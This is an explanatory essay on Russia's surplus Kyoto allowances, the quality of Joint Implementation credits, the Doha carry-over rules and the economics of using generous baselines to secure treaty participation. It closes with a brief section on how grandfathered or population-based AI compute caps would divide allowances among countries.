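The figure of 261 million comes from subtracting the other rows from the total. Credits issued under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto mechanism for projects in countries with emission limits, account for nearly all of it. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin count about 266 million Russian credits in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (2015). About 5 million of those came from forestry projects, which used up forest credits instead of allowances. The other credits used up about 261 million allowances, so Russia can have sold very few allowances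 directly.

Russia also got very little from the forest credits it had fought for at Marrakesh in 2001. It used none of them to meet its limit, and about 627 million were still in the registry at the end of 2017. Countries could not bank forest credits, so Russia could not use them later either.

### Why others sold and Russia did not

Other former communist countries did sell allowances. Point Carbon's *Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* (2012), a market analysis for a campaign group, counts 56 deals for 314 million allowances between 2008 and September 2012. The Czech Republic sold about a third of the allowances, followed by Estonia and Ukraine. Japanese companies bought the most, ahead of the governments of Japan and Spain.

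In all the known deals, the seller promised to spend the money on environmental projects. Russia had proposed this arrangement, called the Green Investment Scheme, but only other countries used it.

The countries that sold early got the highest prices. An allowance sold for about 14 euros in the autumn of 2008, about 10 euros in 2009 and less than 2 euros by the middle of 2012. By then some governments were refusing to sell because the price was too low to pay for credible environmental projects. Ukraine made two deals in 2009, but political scandals and a five-month suspension from trading over irregularities in its emissions reports hurt its chances of making more.

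Russia would have struggled to sell much even if it had tried. In 2009, the busiest year, buyers paid about 1.4 billion euros for 140 million allowances from all sellers combined. Russia alone had almost forty times as many to spare. By September 2012 Point Carbon estimated the total surplus at 13.1 billion allowances and the remaining shortfall at 11.5 million, excluding Canada, which had withdrawn from the Protocol and no longer needed to buy.

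Point Carbon attributes Russia's absence from the market to "domestic political reasons". *A Climate Vision for Russia* (Vatansever and Korppoo, 2012) emphasises the loss of American demand, which left Russia to rely on the more complicated Joint Implementation mechanism.

Russia was slow to set up that mechanism too. The rules it adopted in 2007 never came into operation. It replaced them in 2009 and approved its first projects in 2010. Kollmuss and colleagues blame struggles between ministries and, above all, the government's lack of interest in climate policy. The state-owned bank Sberbank ran the tenders, charged fees for issuing credits and had to approve each contract between a project's owner and the buyer of its credits.

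Russia therefore issued 79% of its credits in 2012, as the market was collapsing. Credits that had cost more than 12 euros in 2010 cost less than 10 cents in early 2013. The Moscow Times reported in March 2012 that prices had fallen by 70% in a year and that new Russian credits were adding to the glut. That July, competing credits from developing countries were approaching 3 euros. At that price, the 210 million credits Russia issued in 2012 would have earned about 630 million euros, mostly for companies.

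Russia also held back some credits on purpose. A decree of September 2011 limited the country to 300 million credits, about 5% of its surplus. "We are not interested in reducing prices," Vsevolod Gavrilov, the head of carbon projects at Sberbank, told The Moscow Times. Economists had recommended this kind of restraint, but Grubb had warned that it would fail if rivals kept selling. Ukraine issued about 500 million project credits, and the price collapsed despite Russia's limit.

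### Turning allowances into project credits

A country that issues a credit for a Joint Implementation project has to give up one of its allowances. If the country has a binding limit, this rule protects the climate even when the project doesn't reduce emissions.

Kollmuss and colleagues give the example of a country that has 10,000 allowances and would emit 12,000 tonnes without any climate policy, so it has to cut 2,000 tonnes. If it issues 1,000 credits to projects that reduce nothing, it has only 9,000 allowances left and has to cut 3,000 tonnes. Its extra cut of 1,000 tonnes offsets the extra 1,000 tonnes that the buyer of the credits emits.

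Russia didn't have to cut its emissions, so the rule gave no protection there. Suppose a country has 100 allowances, emits 67 tonnes and issues five credits to projects that cut no emissions. It still has 95 allowances, 28 more than it needs. The buyer emits five more tonnes, with no cut elsewhere to offset them. The host country has little reason to check its projects closely, because it can spare the allowances and stricter checks would leave its companies with fewer credits to sell.

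Converting allowances into credits also made them easier to sell. The EU's emissions trading system, which covers power stations and heavy industry, accepted project credits but not Kyoto allowances. *Joint Implementation* (Shishlov, Bellassen and Leguet, 2012) found that credits sold for up to 50% more than allowances. *The Phantom Menace* (Carbon Market Watch, 2012) warned that countries could "launder" surplus allowances by converting them into credits.

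Each project needed approval from both the host country and a buyer country. Gavrilov cited this when he said that Russia could not issue billions of credits on its own. But the main checks were up to the host. Projects could go through a UN committee or the host country's own procedure, and 97% of all credits came through the host's procedure. Project owners chose and paid their auditors, and under the host's procedure auditors faced no penalty for poor work.

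### How many of the credits were real?

The most thorough check of these credits was a Stockholm Environment Institute study by Kollmuss and colleagues, funded by the governments of Austria, Finland and Switzerland. The researchers drew a random sample of 60 projects from the 642 that countries had registered by April 2014. The sample was representative of host countries, project types and approval procedures, measured by expected emission cuts rather than by the number of projects.

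They then read each project's public documents to judge whether it would have gone ahead without the money from credits. For example, if a factory had replaced its boilers years before anyone applied for credits, it probably hadn't needed the credits. The researchers also looked at whether the project would have been profitable anyway and whether similar companies were doing the same thing without credits.

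They found the claims implausible for 43% of the projects. These projects were mostly large and accounted for 73% of the credits in the sample. Claims behind another 12% of the credits were questionable.

The researchers also examined the six largest types of project. Only one, the destruction of nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants, had high quality overall. The results for two of the others help to explain why the researchers were so sceptical:

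- **Gas from Russian oil fields:** These projects captured gas that oil companies would otherwise have burned off, and earned 44% of Russia's credits. Most had started six to nine years before an auditor examined them. Their claims imply that without them, Russia's emissions from flaring would have risen well above any level since 1990.
- **Ukrainian coal waste:** These projects removed coal from waste heaps that might catch fire, and earned 44% of Ukraine's credits. Their claims imply that they produced about 30% of all the coal in Ukraine.

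A Ukrainian official told the researchers that his agency "did not make a big issue of additionality", meaning whether a project would have gone ahead without the credits. Project developers said that towards the end they had to transfer credits through selected companies, some of which kept up to half of the credits or their value.

By March 2015, 872 million Joint Implementation credits had been issued, and roughly three quarters of them were unlikely to represent additional emission cuts. About 95% of the credits came from countries with a large expected surplus, which did not have to make up for bad credits with cuts of their own. Kollmuss and colleagues concluded that Joint Implementation may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. EU companies used more than 560 million of the credits, which may have weakened the EU trading system's target by about 400 million tonnes.

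The estimate has two main weaknesses. The judgements about individual projects are subjective, as the researchers acknowledge, and rest on incomplete public documents. The estimate also assumes that countries would never have used the allowances they exchanged for credits. If they had banked those allowances and used them later, the credits would have changed the timing of emissions rather than the total. The assumption turned out to be right for Russia.

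A surplus did not have to lead to bad credits. The researchers had significant concerns about more than 80% of the credits from Russia and Ukraine, but they rated 70% of Poland's credits highly, even though Poland also had a surplus. Poland issued more credits from nitric acid plants, the best type of project, than any other country. The researchers rated 97% of credits highly for Germany, which had no large surplus.

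The choice of auditor may also have mattered. Bureau Veritas worked on projects that produced 78% of all credits. In the sample, 77% of the projects it assessed made implausible claims, compared with 12% of those assessed by other auditors. The gap may partly reflect which projects hired it, since its market share grew towards the end, when countries approved many of the worst projects.

### The Russian gas plants

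The credits seem to have led two Russian chemical plants to generate more of the pollution they were credited for destroying. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* identifies the plants as KCKK Polymer and HaloPolymer. They make a refrigerant and an insulating gas, sulphur hexafluoride (SF6). Making the refrigerant produces HFC-23 as waste, and some SF6 escapes during production. By the Protocol's conversion rates, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, and a tonne of SF6 as much as 23,900 tonnes. At 10 euros a credit, destroying one tonne of HFC-23 could therefore earn 117,000 euros, far more than the destruction cost.

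The plants had a good case for some credits, because burning the waste gases brings in no money of its own and a company has little reason to do it without credits or regulation. But if the number of credits depends on how much waste gas a plant burns, the plant can earn more by producing more waste gas. One of the three projects never had safeguards against this. The other two used a method with safeguards in 2008 and 2009, but in June 2011 they dropped the safeguards and backdated the change to January 2010.

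In a separate 2015 study, summarised by Kollmuss and colleagues, Schneider and Kollmuss compared the projects' monitoring data with earlier levels of waste gas. They treated each gas at each site as a separate plant. At all four plants, waste gas rose abruptly to unprecedented levels just when the plant could earn credits by producing more of it. Output of the main products explained little of the rise, which came mostly from producing more waste gas per tonne of product.

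Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many. That was 66–79% of the credits issued for the periods without safeguards, and more than half of the 54 million the projects earned in total. If the plants burned the extra gas, it did little direct harm to the climate, but buyers could use the extra credits to emit more carbon dioxide.

The timing at all four plants makes an innocent explanation unlikely, although some monitoring reports are missing. The audits do not help the companies' case either. According to the original project documents, the works had already been burning some of their HFC-23 before the projects began, but according to the revised documents they had not. One auditor confirmed the first version and Bureau Veritas confirmed the second.

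### The dispute over carrying allowances over

The Protocol let countries carry over all their unused allowances, and by 2012 these threatened to weaken the next round of limits, which would run from 2013 to 2020. Carbon Market Watch wrote that developed countries' pledges would reduce their emissions to 12–18% below the 1990 level by 2020, but that full use of the old surplus could shrink this cut to about 6%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on climate, had estimated that developed countries needed to cut 25–40% for a reasonable chance of limiting warming to about 2°C.

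The proposed limits were so loose that they would create a new surplus as well. Point Carbon did the sum for the countries likely to take part, in billions of tonnes:

*new allowances: 47.8*

*expected emissions: 47.3*

*project credits they would use: 3.1*

*new surplus: 47.8 + 3.1 − 47.3 = 3.6*

If the EU, Australia and New Zealand had chosen the strictest targets they were considering, the countries would have been short of about 2 billion allowances. The old surplus could have covered that six times over. Under the targets actually on offer, Point Carbon expected banking to make little difference before 2020, because nobody would need the extra allowances. It worried mainly that the extra allowances would weaken later agreements.

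Governments could cancel some or all of the old surplus, let countries keep it but restrict its use, or ban trading by countries that refused new limits. African countries and small island states made the proposals that Carbon Market Watch thought most promising. The EU said little because its members disagreed. Poland, which had about 750 million allowances to spare, wanted countries to remain free to carry over all of their surplus.

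Companies in the EU's own trading system were expected to have 1.5 billion unused allowances at the end of 2012, and EU law let them keep these for later. A Kyoto allowance backed each one, so a ban on banking Kyoto allowances could also have forced EU governments to find replacements.

At Doha in December 2012, governments let countries keep their old allowances but limited their use, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Doha decisions on the Kyoto surplus explained*. A country could use its own banked allowances only to cover emissions above its new limit. It could also buy banked allowances from other countries, up to 2% of its own allowances for the first period. Countries without a new limit could not sell their surplus to countries that had one.

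To curb new surpluses, the conference also required countries to cancel the difference if their limit for 2013 to 2020 was above their average emissions in 2008 to 2010. This mattered most for countries such as Ukraine, which had proposed a limit of 76% of 1990 emissions when it was emitting less than half the 1990 level. Kollmuss and colleagues write that Ukraine would have had to lower its limit to 42% before it could use its old surplus.

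Chen, Gütschow and colleagues (2013) modelled the new rules in *Impact of the Doha outcome on surplus emission allowances and their effect*. They estimated that developed countries' emissions could be 10–11% below 1990 levels if countries outside the second period met their targets at home, and 7–8% below if those countries could trade as well. In the weaker case, most of the reduction came from the cap on new allowances. Without that cap, they found, countries in the second period could have emitted as much until 2020 as they would have with no climate policy and still had allowances left over.

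Russia, Ukraine and Belarus objected to the Doha decisions. The conference president, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah of Qatar, declared them adopted while the Russian delegate was trying to speak, and Russia complained that Al-Attiyah had ignored the requirement for consensus. In June 2013 the three countries blocked the agenda of one of the UN's negotiating bodies throughout a two-week session in Bonn, demanding a discussion of how the conferences take decisions.

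Russia had already given up its best claim to the surplus at the end of 2011, when it refused a second set of emission limits because they would not cover all large emitters. Vatansever and Korppoo add that delays to Joint Implementation had kept Russia from earning money under the Protocol, which weakened its interest in staying. Carbon Market Watch reported in 2012 that Russia still expected to sell its surplus, although under the existing rules a country without a limit could not trade.

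The Doha rules confirmed that Russia could not use its surplus allowances in the second commitment period. The cap on new allowances mattered more to Ukraine and Belarus, because they had proposed emission limits for that period and Russia had not.

### Russia's targets under the Paris Agreement

Russia accepted the 2015 Paris Agreement in 2019, according to the Russian legal research centre ICLRC (2023). Under that agreement, countries choose their own targets and receive no Kyoto allowances. Russia therefore could not carry its surplus into it, but kept 1990 as the baseline for its target.

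Russia's targets have remained easy to meet. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, Russia offered to keep its 2020 emissions 25% below the 1990 level. In 2010 they were already 34% below. Its target for 2030 was 30% below the 1990 level, and in August 2025 Putin signed a decree setting a target of 33–35% below for 2035.

Both of the later targets count the carbon that Russia's forests absorb. In the first commitment period, Russia's emissions averaged 67% of the 1990 level without any credit for forests. The 2035 target, nominally a cut of about a third, could therefore allow Russia's factories, power stations and vehicles to emit more than they did in 2008 to 2012. How much more depends on how Russia measures the carbon its forests absorb.

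### What the treaty gained and lost

Russia's ratification brought the Protocol into force. The other countries got binding limits, an international market and common rules for reporting emissions without negotiating a new treaty. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found from the final data that only nine of the 36 countries that took part fully emitted more than their limits. All nine made up the difference through the Protocol's trading and project mechanisms.

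Shishlov and colleagues count every country as compliant. Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol* (2015) reports one exception. In November 2015, Ukraine had not handed in enough allowances to cover its emissions. It held enough to do so, so this was an accounting failure and Ukraine had not exceeded its emissions limit.

Together, the countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed, with Russia accounting for about 1.1 billion of this. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion of the total to surplus allowances. They point out that the group would still have met its combined target without the surplus, but the margin would have been only about 0.2 billion tonnes a year. They also estimate that American and Canadian participation would have used up a net 1 billion tonnes a year. If these figures can be added, the group would have missed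 its target by about 0.8 billion tonnes a year with both countries in the treaty and no surplus.

The reporting rules brought Russia's emissions under regular outside review. For the UNFCCC's *Report on the individual review* (2016), an international team of experts checked Russia's final accounts and raised no objections. The rules helped researchers find bad credits, although they did not stop companies from claiming them. Kollmuss and colleagues compared the projects' claims with Russia's official inventory and found that they did not match.

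Most of the surplus did no direct damage, because nobody used it to justify extra emissions. Worldwide, countries sold only about 450 million surplus allowances, less than 4% of the surplus, and some of the proceeds may have paid for real emission cuts. Adding the 600 million tonnes from doubtful project credits gives a rough upper estimate of 1 billion tonnes of extra emissions, about half of what Russia emits in a year.

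The indirect harm may have been greater, though it is harder to measure. Russia's limit never gave it a reason to cut emissions, and the dispute over banking took up years of negotiations. The Doha amendment, which set the second round of limits, took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

The other countries probably still gained more than they lost from Russia's surplus, because they got a working treaty and Russia sold only a small part of the excess. But the surplus did not keep Russia in the system. Russia had sold so few of its allowances that it had little to lose by refusing another emissions limit.

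## When can a generous baseline buy a country's participation?

A generous baseline can buy a country's participation when the country can sell its spare allowances for more than the treaty costs it. The revenue depends on the price of allowances as much as on their number, so if allowances are cheap, the country may need some other inducement. Selling spare allowances also weakens the treaty because the buyers can then emit more. Spare allowances are worth giving only if the country's absence would do more harm than these extra emissions.

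### Allowances as a payment

In a competitive market, the way governments first divide the allowances determines who pays for emission cuts, but not where the cuts happen. Suppose allowances cost $20 each, and a country that would emit 100 tonnes without any policy could cut 10 of those tonnes for less than $20 each. If it receives 90 allowances, it makes the cuts because buying allowances would cost more. If it receives 110, it still makes them, because each tonne it cuts frees an allowance that it can sell for $20. It emits 90 tonnes either way, but with 110 allowances it can sell 20 and earn $400.

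Governments can therefore use the allocation to pay reluctant countries to join without making the cuts more expensive. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if people can trade rights cheaply, the same people will end up holding them, whoever held them first. *Reconstructing Climate Policy* (Stewart and Wiener 2003) applies this idea to climate treaties. A treaty binds only the countries that consent to it, so each has to expect to gain. Countries with tradable allowances can shift the burden after the negotiations, which they can't do under a technology standard or a fixed tax, so a poor initial allocation is less likely to keep a country out.

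This argument assumes that trading is cheap and that emitters face the allowance price. It also assumes a fixed total, so that extra allowances for one country come out of another's share. But under Kyoto, the total was just the sum of the national limits, so a higher limit for Russia raised the total.

The final condition is that no seller is large enough to influence the price, and Russia and Ukraine clearly were. A large seller that holds allowances back to keep the price up has less reason to cut its own emissions, because each cut frees another allowance it would rather not sell. Bernard and colleagues summarise studies from before the American exit in which Russia and Ukraine could raise the price by about 40% this way. The price would then be nearly three times the cost of cutting one more tonne in Russia. Buyers would make expensive cuts at home while Russia left cheap ones undone,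 so the initial division of allowances would affect where emissions were cut.

### The condition for joining

A country that looks only at its own gains and losses will join if:

*B − C + p × N + L ≥ S*

All the terms except p and N are sums of money, measured against a world without the treaty:

- **B** is the country's benefit from the treaty, such as less climate damage and cleaner air. It can be negative, for example if the treaty reduces the country's fuel exports.
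- **C** is what the country spends on cutting its own emissions.
- **p** is the price of an allowance.
- **N** is the country's net sales, the allowances it sells minus those it buys. It is negative for a buyer.
- **L** is the value of any linked concession, such as easier terms for joining a trade organisation.
- **S** is what the country gets by staying out. If the treaty goes ahead anyway, S includes the benefit of other countries' cuts and any industry that moves in to avoid their limits. If the treaty fails, S is zero.

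Suppose a fuel exporter would emit 100 million tonnes a year and receives 120 million allowances. The treaty would cost it $200 million a year in lost exports, after subtracting any climate benefit. The country is pivotal, meaning the treaty cannot take effect without it, so S is zero. It cuts 10 million tonnes at an average cost of $10 a tonne if the allowance price is $20, and 2 million at an average cost of $2 if the price is $4. It sells all the allowances it does not need.

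| Million dollars a year | Price of $20 | Price of $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the treaty (B) | −200 | −200 |
| Cost of cuts (C) | −100 | −4 |
| Allowance sales (p × N) | 30 million × $20 = +600 | 22 million × $4 = +88 |
| Total without a concession | +300 | −116 |

At a price of $20, the country gains $300 million a year and joins without further incentives. At $4, it loses $116 million, so it will refuse unless the others offer a concession worth at least that much. With these numbers, it breaks even at about $9.

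The other countries could cover the loss by offering extra allowances instead, but this would take 29 million at $4 each, compared with fewer than 6 million at $20. The extra supply would also push the price down further. Negotiators therefore have to weaken the treaty far more to make the same payment when allowances are cheap.

Russia's position moved in this direction when the United States refused to join and the expected allowance price collapsed. The example exaggerates the problem, because Russia still gained in Bernard and colleagues' models. The example also holds losses on fuel exports constant, although a lower allowance price would reduce them.

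The formula treats the country as a single decision-maker, but the people who bear the costs often don't receive the income. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* finds that political opposition to ratification was stronger in countries with more demanding Kyoto targets. A government may therefore care more about a cost to its industries than about an equal payment into its treasury.

### Why the last country can hold out

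A pivotal country can ask for more than its costs because the others would lose the whole treaty without it. Suppose the treaty is worth $1 billion a year to the other countries in the example. At a price of $4, any concession worth between $116 million and $1 billion leaves both sides better off than no treaty. The country has an incentive to hide the smallest concession it would accept.

If the treaty could go ahead without this country, its fuel exports would suffer whether it joined or not. It would lose $200 million by staying out but only $116 million by joining, so it would join without any concession, even with the same allowances. Being able to stop the treaty gives the country bargaining power, but also a reason to refuse, because refusing would protect its exports.

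Being pivotal can instead encourage a country to join if it benefits from other countries' cuts. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, notes that each country is usually tempted to stay out and enjoy the others' efforts. But if the treaty is one ratification short of taking effect, the next country to ratify brings everyone else's cuts into force, which may be reason enough to join. Barrett warns that this incentive may not work, and that it doesn't apply to later countries because their ratification changes nothing for the existing members.

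The last country needed to bring a treaty into force has the most bargaining power because the others have no substitute for it. Russia was not yet in that position in 2000. The European Union had proposed limits on trading that would have reduced Russia's income from allowances. Sergey Paltsev concluded in his 2000 paper *The Kyoto Protocol* that Russia and Ukraine had reason not to ratify but could not credibly threaten to block the treaty by themselves. They needed allies among the countries that wanted to buy allowances. The United States' refusal to ratify a year later made Russia's threat credible.

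If countries gain by ratifying last, several may wait for the others to go first, and the treaty may stall. A lower threshold reduces this danger. If Kyoto had required ratification by countries with 40% of the 1990 emissions rather than 55%, the ratifications of 2002 would have been enough without Russia. But a low threshold gives governments less assurance that their competitors will face limits too, and some might not have ratified on those terms.

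Holding out is also risky. The other countries may give up or negotiate a different agreement, and the country that waited then loses whatever it would have gained from joining. The others also have to believe its refusal, which is hard if they can see that its limit costs it nothing.

### The case for headroom

Negotiators give a country headroom when they deliberately set its allowances above its expected need, so that joining costs it nothing or it profits. Stewart and Wiener proposed this for China in 2003, when neither China nor the United States had a binding emissions limit. They wanted the two countries to set up a joint trading system and later enter a revised Kyoto Protocol together.

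They argued that China might see only disadvantages in joining, because limits could slow its growth and some forecasts suggested that it would benefit from a warmer climate. It would therefore have to be "paid to play". They suggested setting China's limit at or near what it would emit without any climate policy, perhaps with some extra allowances. In *Climate Change Policy and Policy Change in China*, Wiener (2008) still defended appealing to China's national interest when others preferred to appeal to moral obligation.

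Stewart and Wiener cite projections for 2010 from economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The projections assumed that the United States would take part. With worldwide trading, China would sell about 1.6 billion allowances at $6.50 each and earn $6.2 billion after paying for its own cuts. Industrialised countries would save $94 billion compared with making all their cuts at home, but only $32 billion if they could trade just among themselves.

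A cap set above a country's emissions can still limit their later growth. Kyoto set no cap on developing countries' emissions, so factories could move to those countries to avoid limits elsewhere. Under Stewart and Wiener's plan, China could eventually use up its spare allowances, and any further growth in emissions would then cost it money. Companies that earned money from trading allowances would also have a reason to lobby for staying in the agreement.

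Stewart and Wiener thought the existing members would prefer to admit China and the United States at the same time. China joining alone would lower the price of allowances and hurt the sellers, Russia and Ukraine, while the United States joining alone would raise the price and hurt buyers such as Japan and the European Union.

China never took on a Kyoto limit, with or without headroom. Stewart and Wiener themselves suggested that it might refuse because it feared its economy would grow faster than forecast and hit the limit, or because it was holding out for a better offer. It could also sell credits from individual projects through Kyoto's clean development mechanism without accepting a national limit. That income raises S in the participation condition, so the treaty's own rules made staying out more attractive.

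Stewart and Wiener cite Russia and Ukraine as proof that surplus allowances, or headroom, can persuade countries to join a treaty, since both would probably have stayed out of Kyoto without them. They are probably right about Russia, but a smaller surplus would also have persuaded it to join, and even the surplus it received did not make it ratify promptly.

### The case against headroom

The most direct objection is that headroom loosens the overall limit. Barrett illustrates this with emissions forecasts for 2000, applying the Kyoto limits as if they were already in force. The figures are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide:

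*American limit plus Russia's expected emissions: 4,610 + 1,983 = 6,593*

*American limit plus Russian limit: 4,610 + 2,389 = 6,999*

If the United States bought all of Russia's spare allowances, the two countries' total could therefore rise by 406 million tonnes, or about 6%.

Barrett did not count all of this as a loss, because if Russia's limit had been tighter, the other countries would have had fewer cheap allowances to buy and would probably have insisted on looser limits for themselves. He objected that Russia and the other former communist countries got more than they needed to make joining worthwhile, so the extra "gave away something for nothing". Negotiators could have moved some of those allowances to other countries, keeping the total the same and making the treaty more attractive to those countries.

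Giving one country more allowances than it needs also encourages others to ask for the same. Batruch pointed out that developing countries could cite Russia's surplus as a precedent. But they had arguably already received something comparable, since they could emit without limit until at least 2012.

These claims would be costly to satisfy, and each new recipient would reduce the value of what earlier recipients got. In the MIT projections, the former Soviet countries gain $33 billion in 2010 if only countries with Kyoto limits can trade, but $4 billion if trading is worldwide. Countries that already have headroom therefore have a strong reason to oppose offering it to others.

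A country with spare allowances also has mixed interests when governments negotiate the next limits. Strict limits on other countries raise the price of its allowances, but it wants to keep a generous limit for itself. At Doha in 2012, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus objected when the other governments restricted surpluses.

Helm (2003), in *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices*, shows that when each country chooses its own number of allowances, trading makes cuts cheaper but doesn't necessarily reduce pollution. A government can issue an extra allowance for nothing and sell it at the market price. Countries that worry more about pollution usually issue fewer allowances when they can trade them, but those that worry less may issue enough extra to offset the reduction.

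*International emissions trading with endogenous taxes* (2010) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that trading mainly redistributes income and emissions are as high as they would be without cooperation. Rosendahl, Böhringer and Dijkstra find that countries that export allowances tend to have more strategic power than importers.

These models leave out a check that existed at Kyoto, where the other governments had to accept each country's limit. But the check was weak and did not stop Russia and Ukraine from loosening their limits at the last minute.

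Generous allocations can also reward countries for being unprepared. In *On International Cooperation*, a survey of treaty theory, Harstad (2024) explains that a country with plenty of clean energy can meet a tight limit cheaply, so it tends to get fewer allowances. A country that has invested less in clean energy can hold up the talks until it gets better terms. If governments expect this, they invest less before the negotiations, and a series of short-term agreements can leave everyone worse off than no agreement.

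A generous baseline cannot always secure every country's participation, either. *A note on international emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices* (D'Amato, 2011) compares emission limits that countries set separately with limits they set jointly. Joint limits are better for the environment and for total welfare, but some countries may still refuse them, and in some cases no redistribution of the allowances can persuade every country to join.

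### When a weaker treaty is better than none

Defenders of headroom can reply that a strict treaty achieves little if few countries join it. According to Harstad, no more than three countries stay in an ambitious agreement in many simple models. Each member has to make expensive cuts that mostly benefit others, so it saves a lot of money by leaving. Modest targets reduce that temptation, and wider participation can make up for the smaller cuts. For example, ten countries that each cut 8 million tonnes cut 80 million in total, while three that each cut 20 million cut 60 million.

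Finus (2004) and Finus and Maus (2008, *Modesty May Pay!*) develop this argument formally. They find that modest targets can attract enough extra members to increase the total emissions cut, although the result still falls short of the best possible outcome.

This supports modest cuts better than it supports a surplus. The countries in the example each cut something, whereas a country with surplus allowances may cut nothing and sell them, which lets others emit more. Suppose the other members would have to cut 100 million tonnes to meet their limits, but they replace 20 million tonnes of those cuts with spare allowances bought from a new member. The remaining cut of 80 million tonnes is much better than none if the treaty could not exist without the new member, but if the others would have gone ahead anyway, its entry has reduced the cut by a fifth.

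Real cuts in the new member don't change this total if it sells the allowances they free up. The cuts do make the treaty cheaper, and the buyers might accept stricter limits in return, but negotiators would have to secure those limits before granting the headroom. A limit with headroom can also prevent later growth in the new member's emissions, but only if the country would otherwise have exceeded the limit and stays in the treaty once it reaches it.

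Some headroom serves as insurance against unexpectedly fast growth, and negotiators can provide that insurance without a permanent surplus. They could let a country's limit rise with its economic output. Stewart and Wiener thought this might attract developing countries, but warned that governments could exaggerate their output and that total emissions would be less predictable. Negotiators could also agree to sell extra allowances at a fixed price if the market price rises above that level. Either arrangement could have answered the fear that Kyoto would restrict Russia's growth, and would have given Russia fewer allowances to sell if growth was slow.

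### Headroom, cash, concessions and penalties

In the participation condition, headroom raises a country's net sales, N. A cash payment would count the same way as a linked concession, L. A trade penalty lowers S by making staying out more expensive. These four measures also differ in how visible they are to the public, how easily governments can withdraw them, and how much they interfere with the treaty's aim.

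| Inducement | Visibility | Can governments take it back? | Cost to the treaty's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom | Low at first, higher once sales begin | Not after the country has sold the allowances | Extra emissions if the country sells or uses them |
| Cash | High, because it appears in public budgets | Yes, if they pay in instalments | None directly, but payments for cuts can encourage more pollution |
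| Linked concession | Often low, because governments can deny the link | Usually only until the other agreement takes effect | Usually small, because the cost falls on another policy |
| Trade penalty | High | Yes, when the country joins | Little, unless it starts a wider trade dispute |

Headroom becomes visible once buyers start paying for it. Stewart and Wiener quote the economist Mustafa Babiker and his colleagues, who estimated that American participation in Kyoto would send almost $20 billion a year to Russia and Ukraine. In 1999 the United States spent $9 billion on aid to the whole world. Babiker and his colleagues doubted that such payments could last politically, especially since part of the money would pay for "hot air". Stewart and Wiener replied that private companies would make the payments in return for something they needed, so imports were a fairer comparison than aid. The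 comparison with imports is economically reasonable, but voters might not accept it.

A country could also sell its spare allowances and then leave the treaty. The main safeguard Stewart and Wiener proposed was to issue allowances gradually, so that a country would lose future income by leaving. They also suggested requiring a country to match each sale of spare allowances with a sale of allowances freed up by real emission cuts.

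Kyoto's rules included a different safeguard. A seller had to keep either 90% of its allowances or enough to cover five times its latest reviewed annual emissions, whichever was less. This would not have stopped Russia from selling its surplus, though Stewart and Wiener objected that it would stop countries from doing so. A country that emitted 70% of its limit had to keep 70% of its allowances and could sell the other 30%.

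Paying countries in cash avoids creating spare allowances, but governments can still disagree over baselines. The economist David Bradford proposed a central fund that would pay countries to emit less than they otherwise would. Governments would first have to agree on what each country would otherwise emit, which Stewart and Wiener thought might be almost as hard as agreeing on limits. Payments for cuts can also make polluting industries more profitable and so encourage them to expand. A national limit prevents this only if it is tight enough to restrict the country's emissions.

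A linked concession does little damage to the treaty's aim, and it can be worth a lot even if allowances are cheap. But the treaty's supporters must control something the reluctant country wants. The concession may also hurt people who have nothing to do with the original problem, such as the European manufacturers who competed with Russian factories that used cheap gas.

Trade penalties have worked in at least one environmental treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which is phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals between members and non-members. Barrett credits these restrictions with making participation almost universal. When Russia said it could not meet a 1996 deadline, the treaty's implementation committee threatened it with trade sanctions. That threat and an offer of financial aid persuaded Russia to prepare a plan to comply.

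Penalties would be harder to use in a climate treaty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that such a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Countries that block imports hurt their own consumers, so they may not carry out the threat. A penalty written into a treaty also can't work against a country that can stop the treaty from taking effect. In 2004 the closest thing to a penalty for Russia was the European Union's power to withhold consent to its WTO entry.

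## What would grandfathered compute allowances give each country?

If governments capped the world's AI chips today and gave out allowances in proportion to the chips already in place, the United States would get about 72% of the allowances and China about 10%. If they gave out allowances by population instead, the United States would get about 4% and China about 17%. No such cap exists. Some proposals for limiting AI computing power, or compute, set one ceiling for everyone and so need no national shares. Others give or sell allowances to companies without settling how much each country would get.

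### What a cap would count

Governments could limit the chips a country owns, the chips it produces, or the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a single AI system.

A limit on the world's total number of chips has to be divided among countries. If the limit were 100 million, each chip in Texas would leave one fewer for everywhere else, including Shanghai. A ceiling on training runs doesn't have to be divided, because it works more like a speed limit, which applies to every driver.

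Each country's allowance would also depend on whether governments count the chips it owns or the chips it produces. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, projects that China's Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as America's Nvidia. China's share of the chips in use is considerably larger, so it would fare worse if governments divided a production cap by existing output. Governments would also have to decide whether to credit Nvidia's chips to the United States, where Nvidia designs them, or to Taiwan, where factories make them.

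The best-developed proposal for a uniform ceiling comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban every training run above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is low by current standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations, and the largest runs are approaching 10^27, a thousand times the ceiling, as Bornstein and Bedi (2026) note in *AI Cap-and-Trade*.

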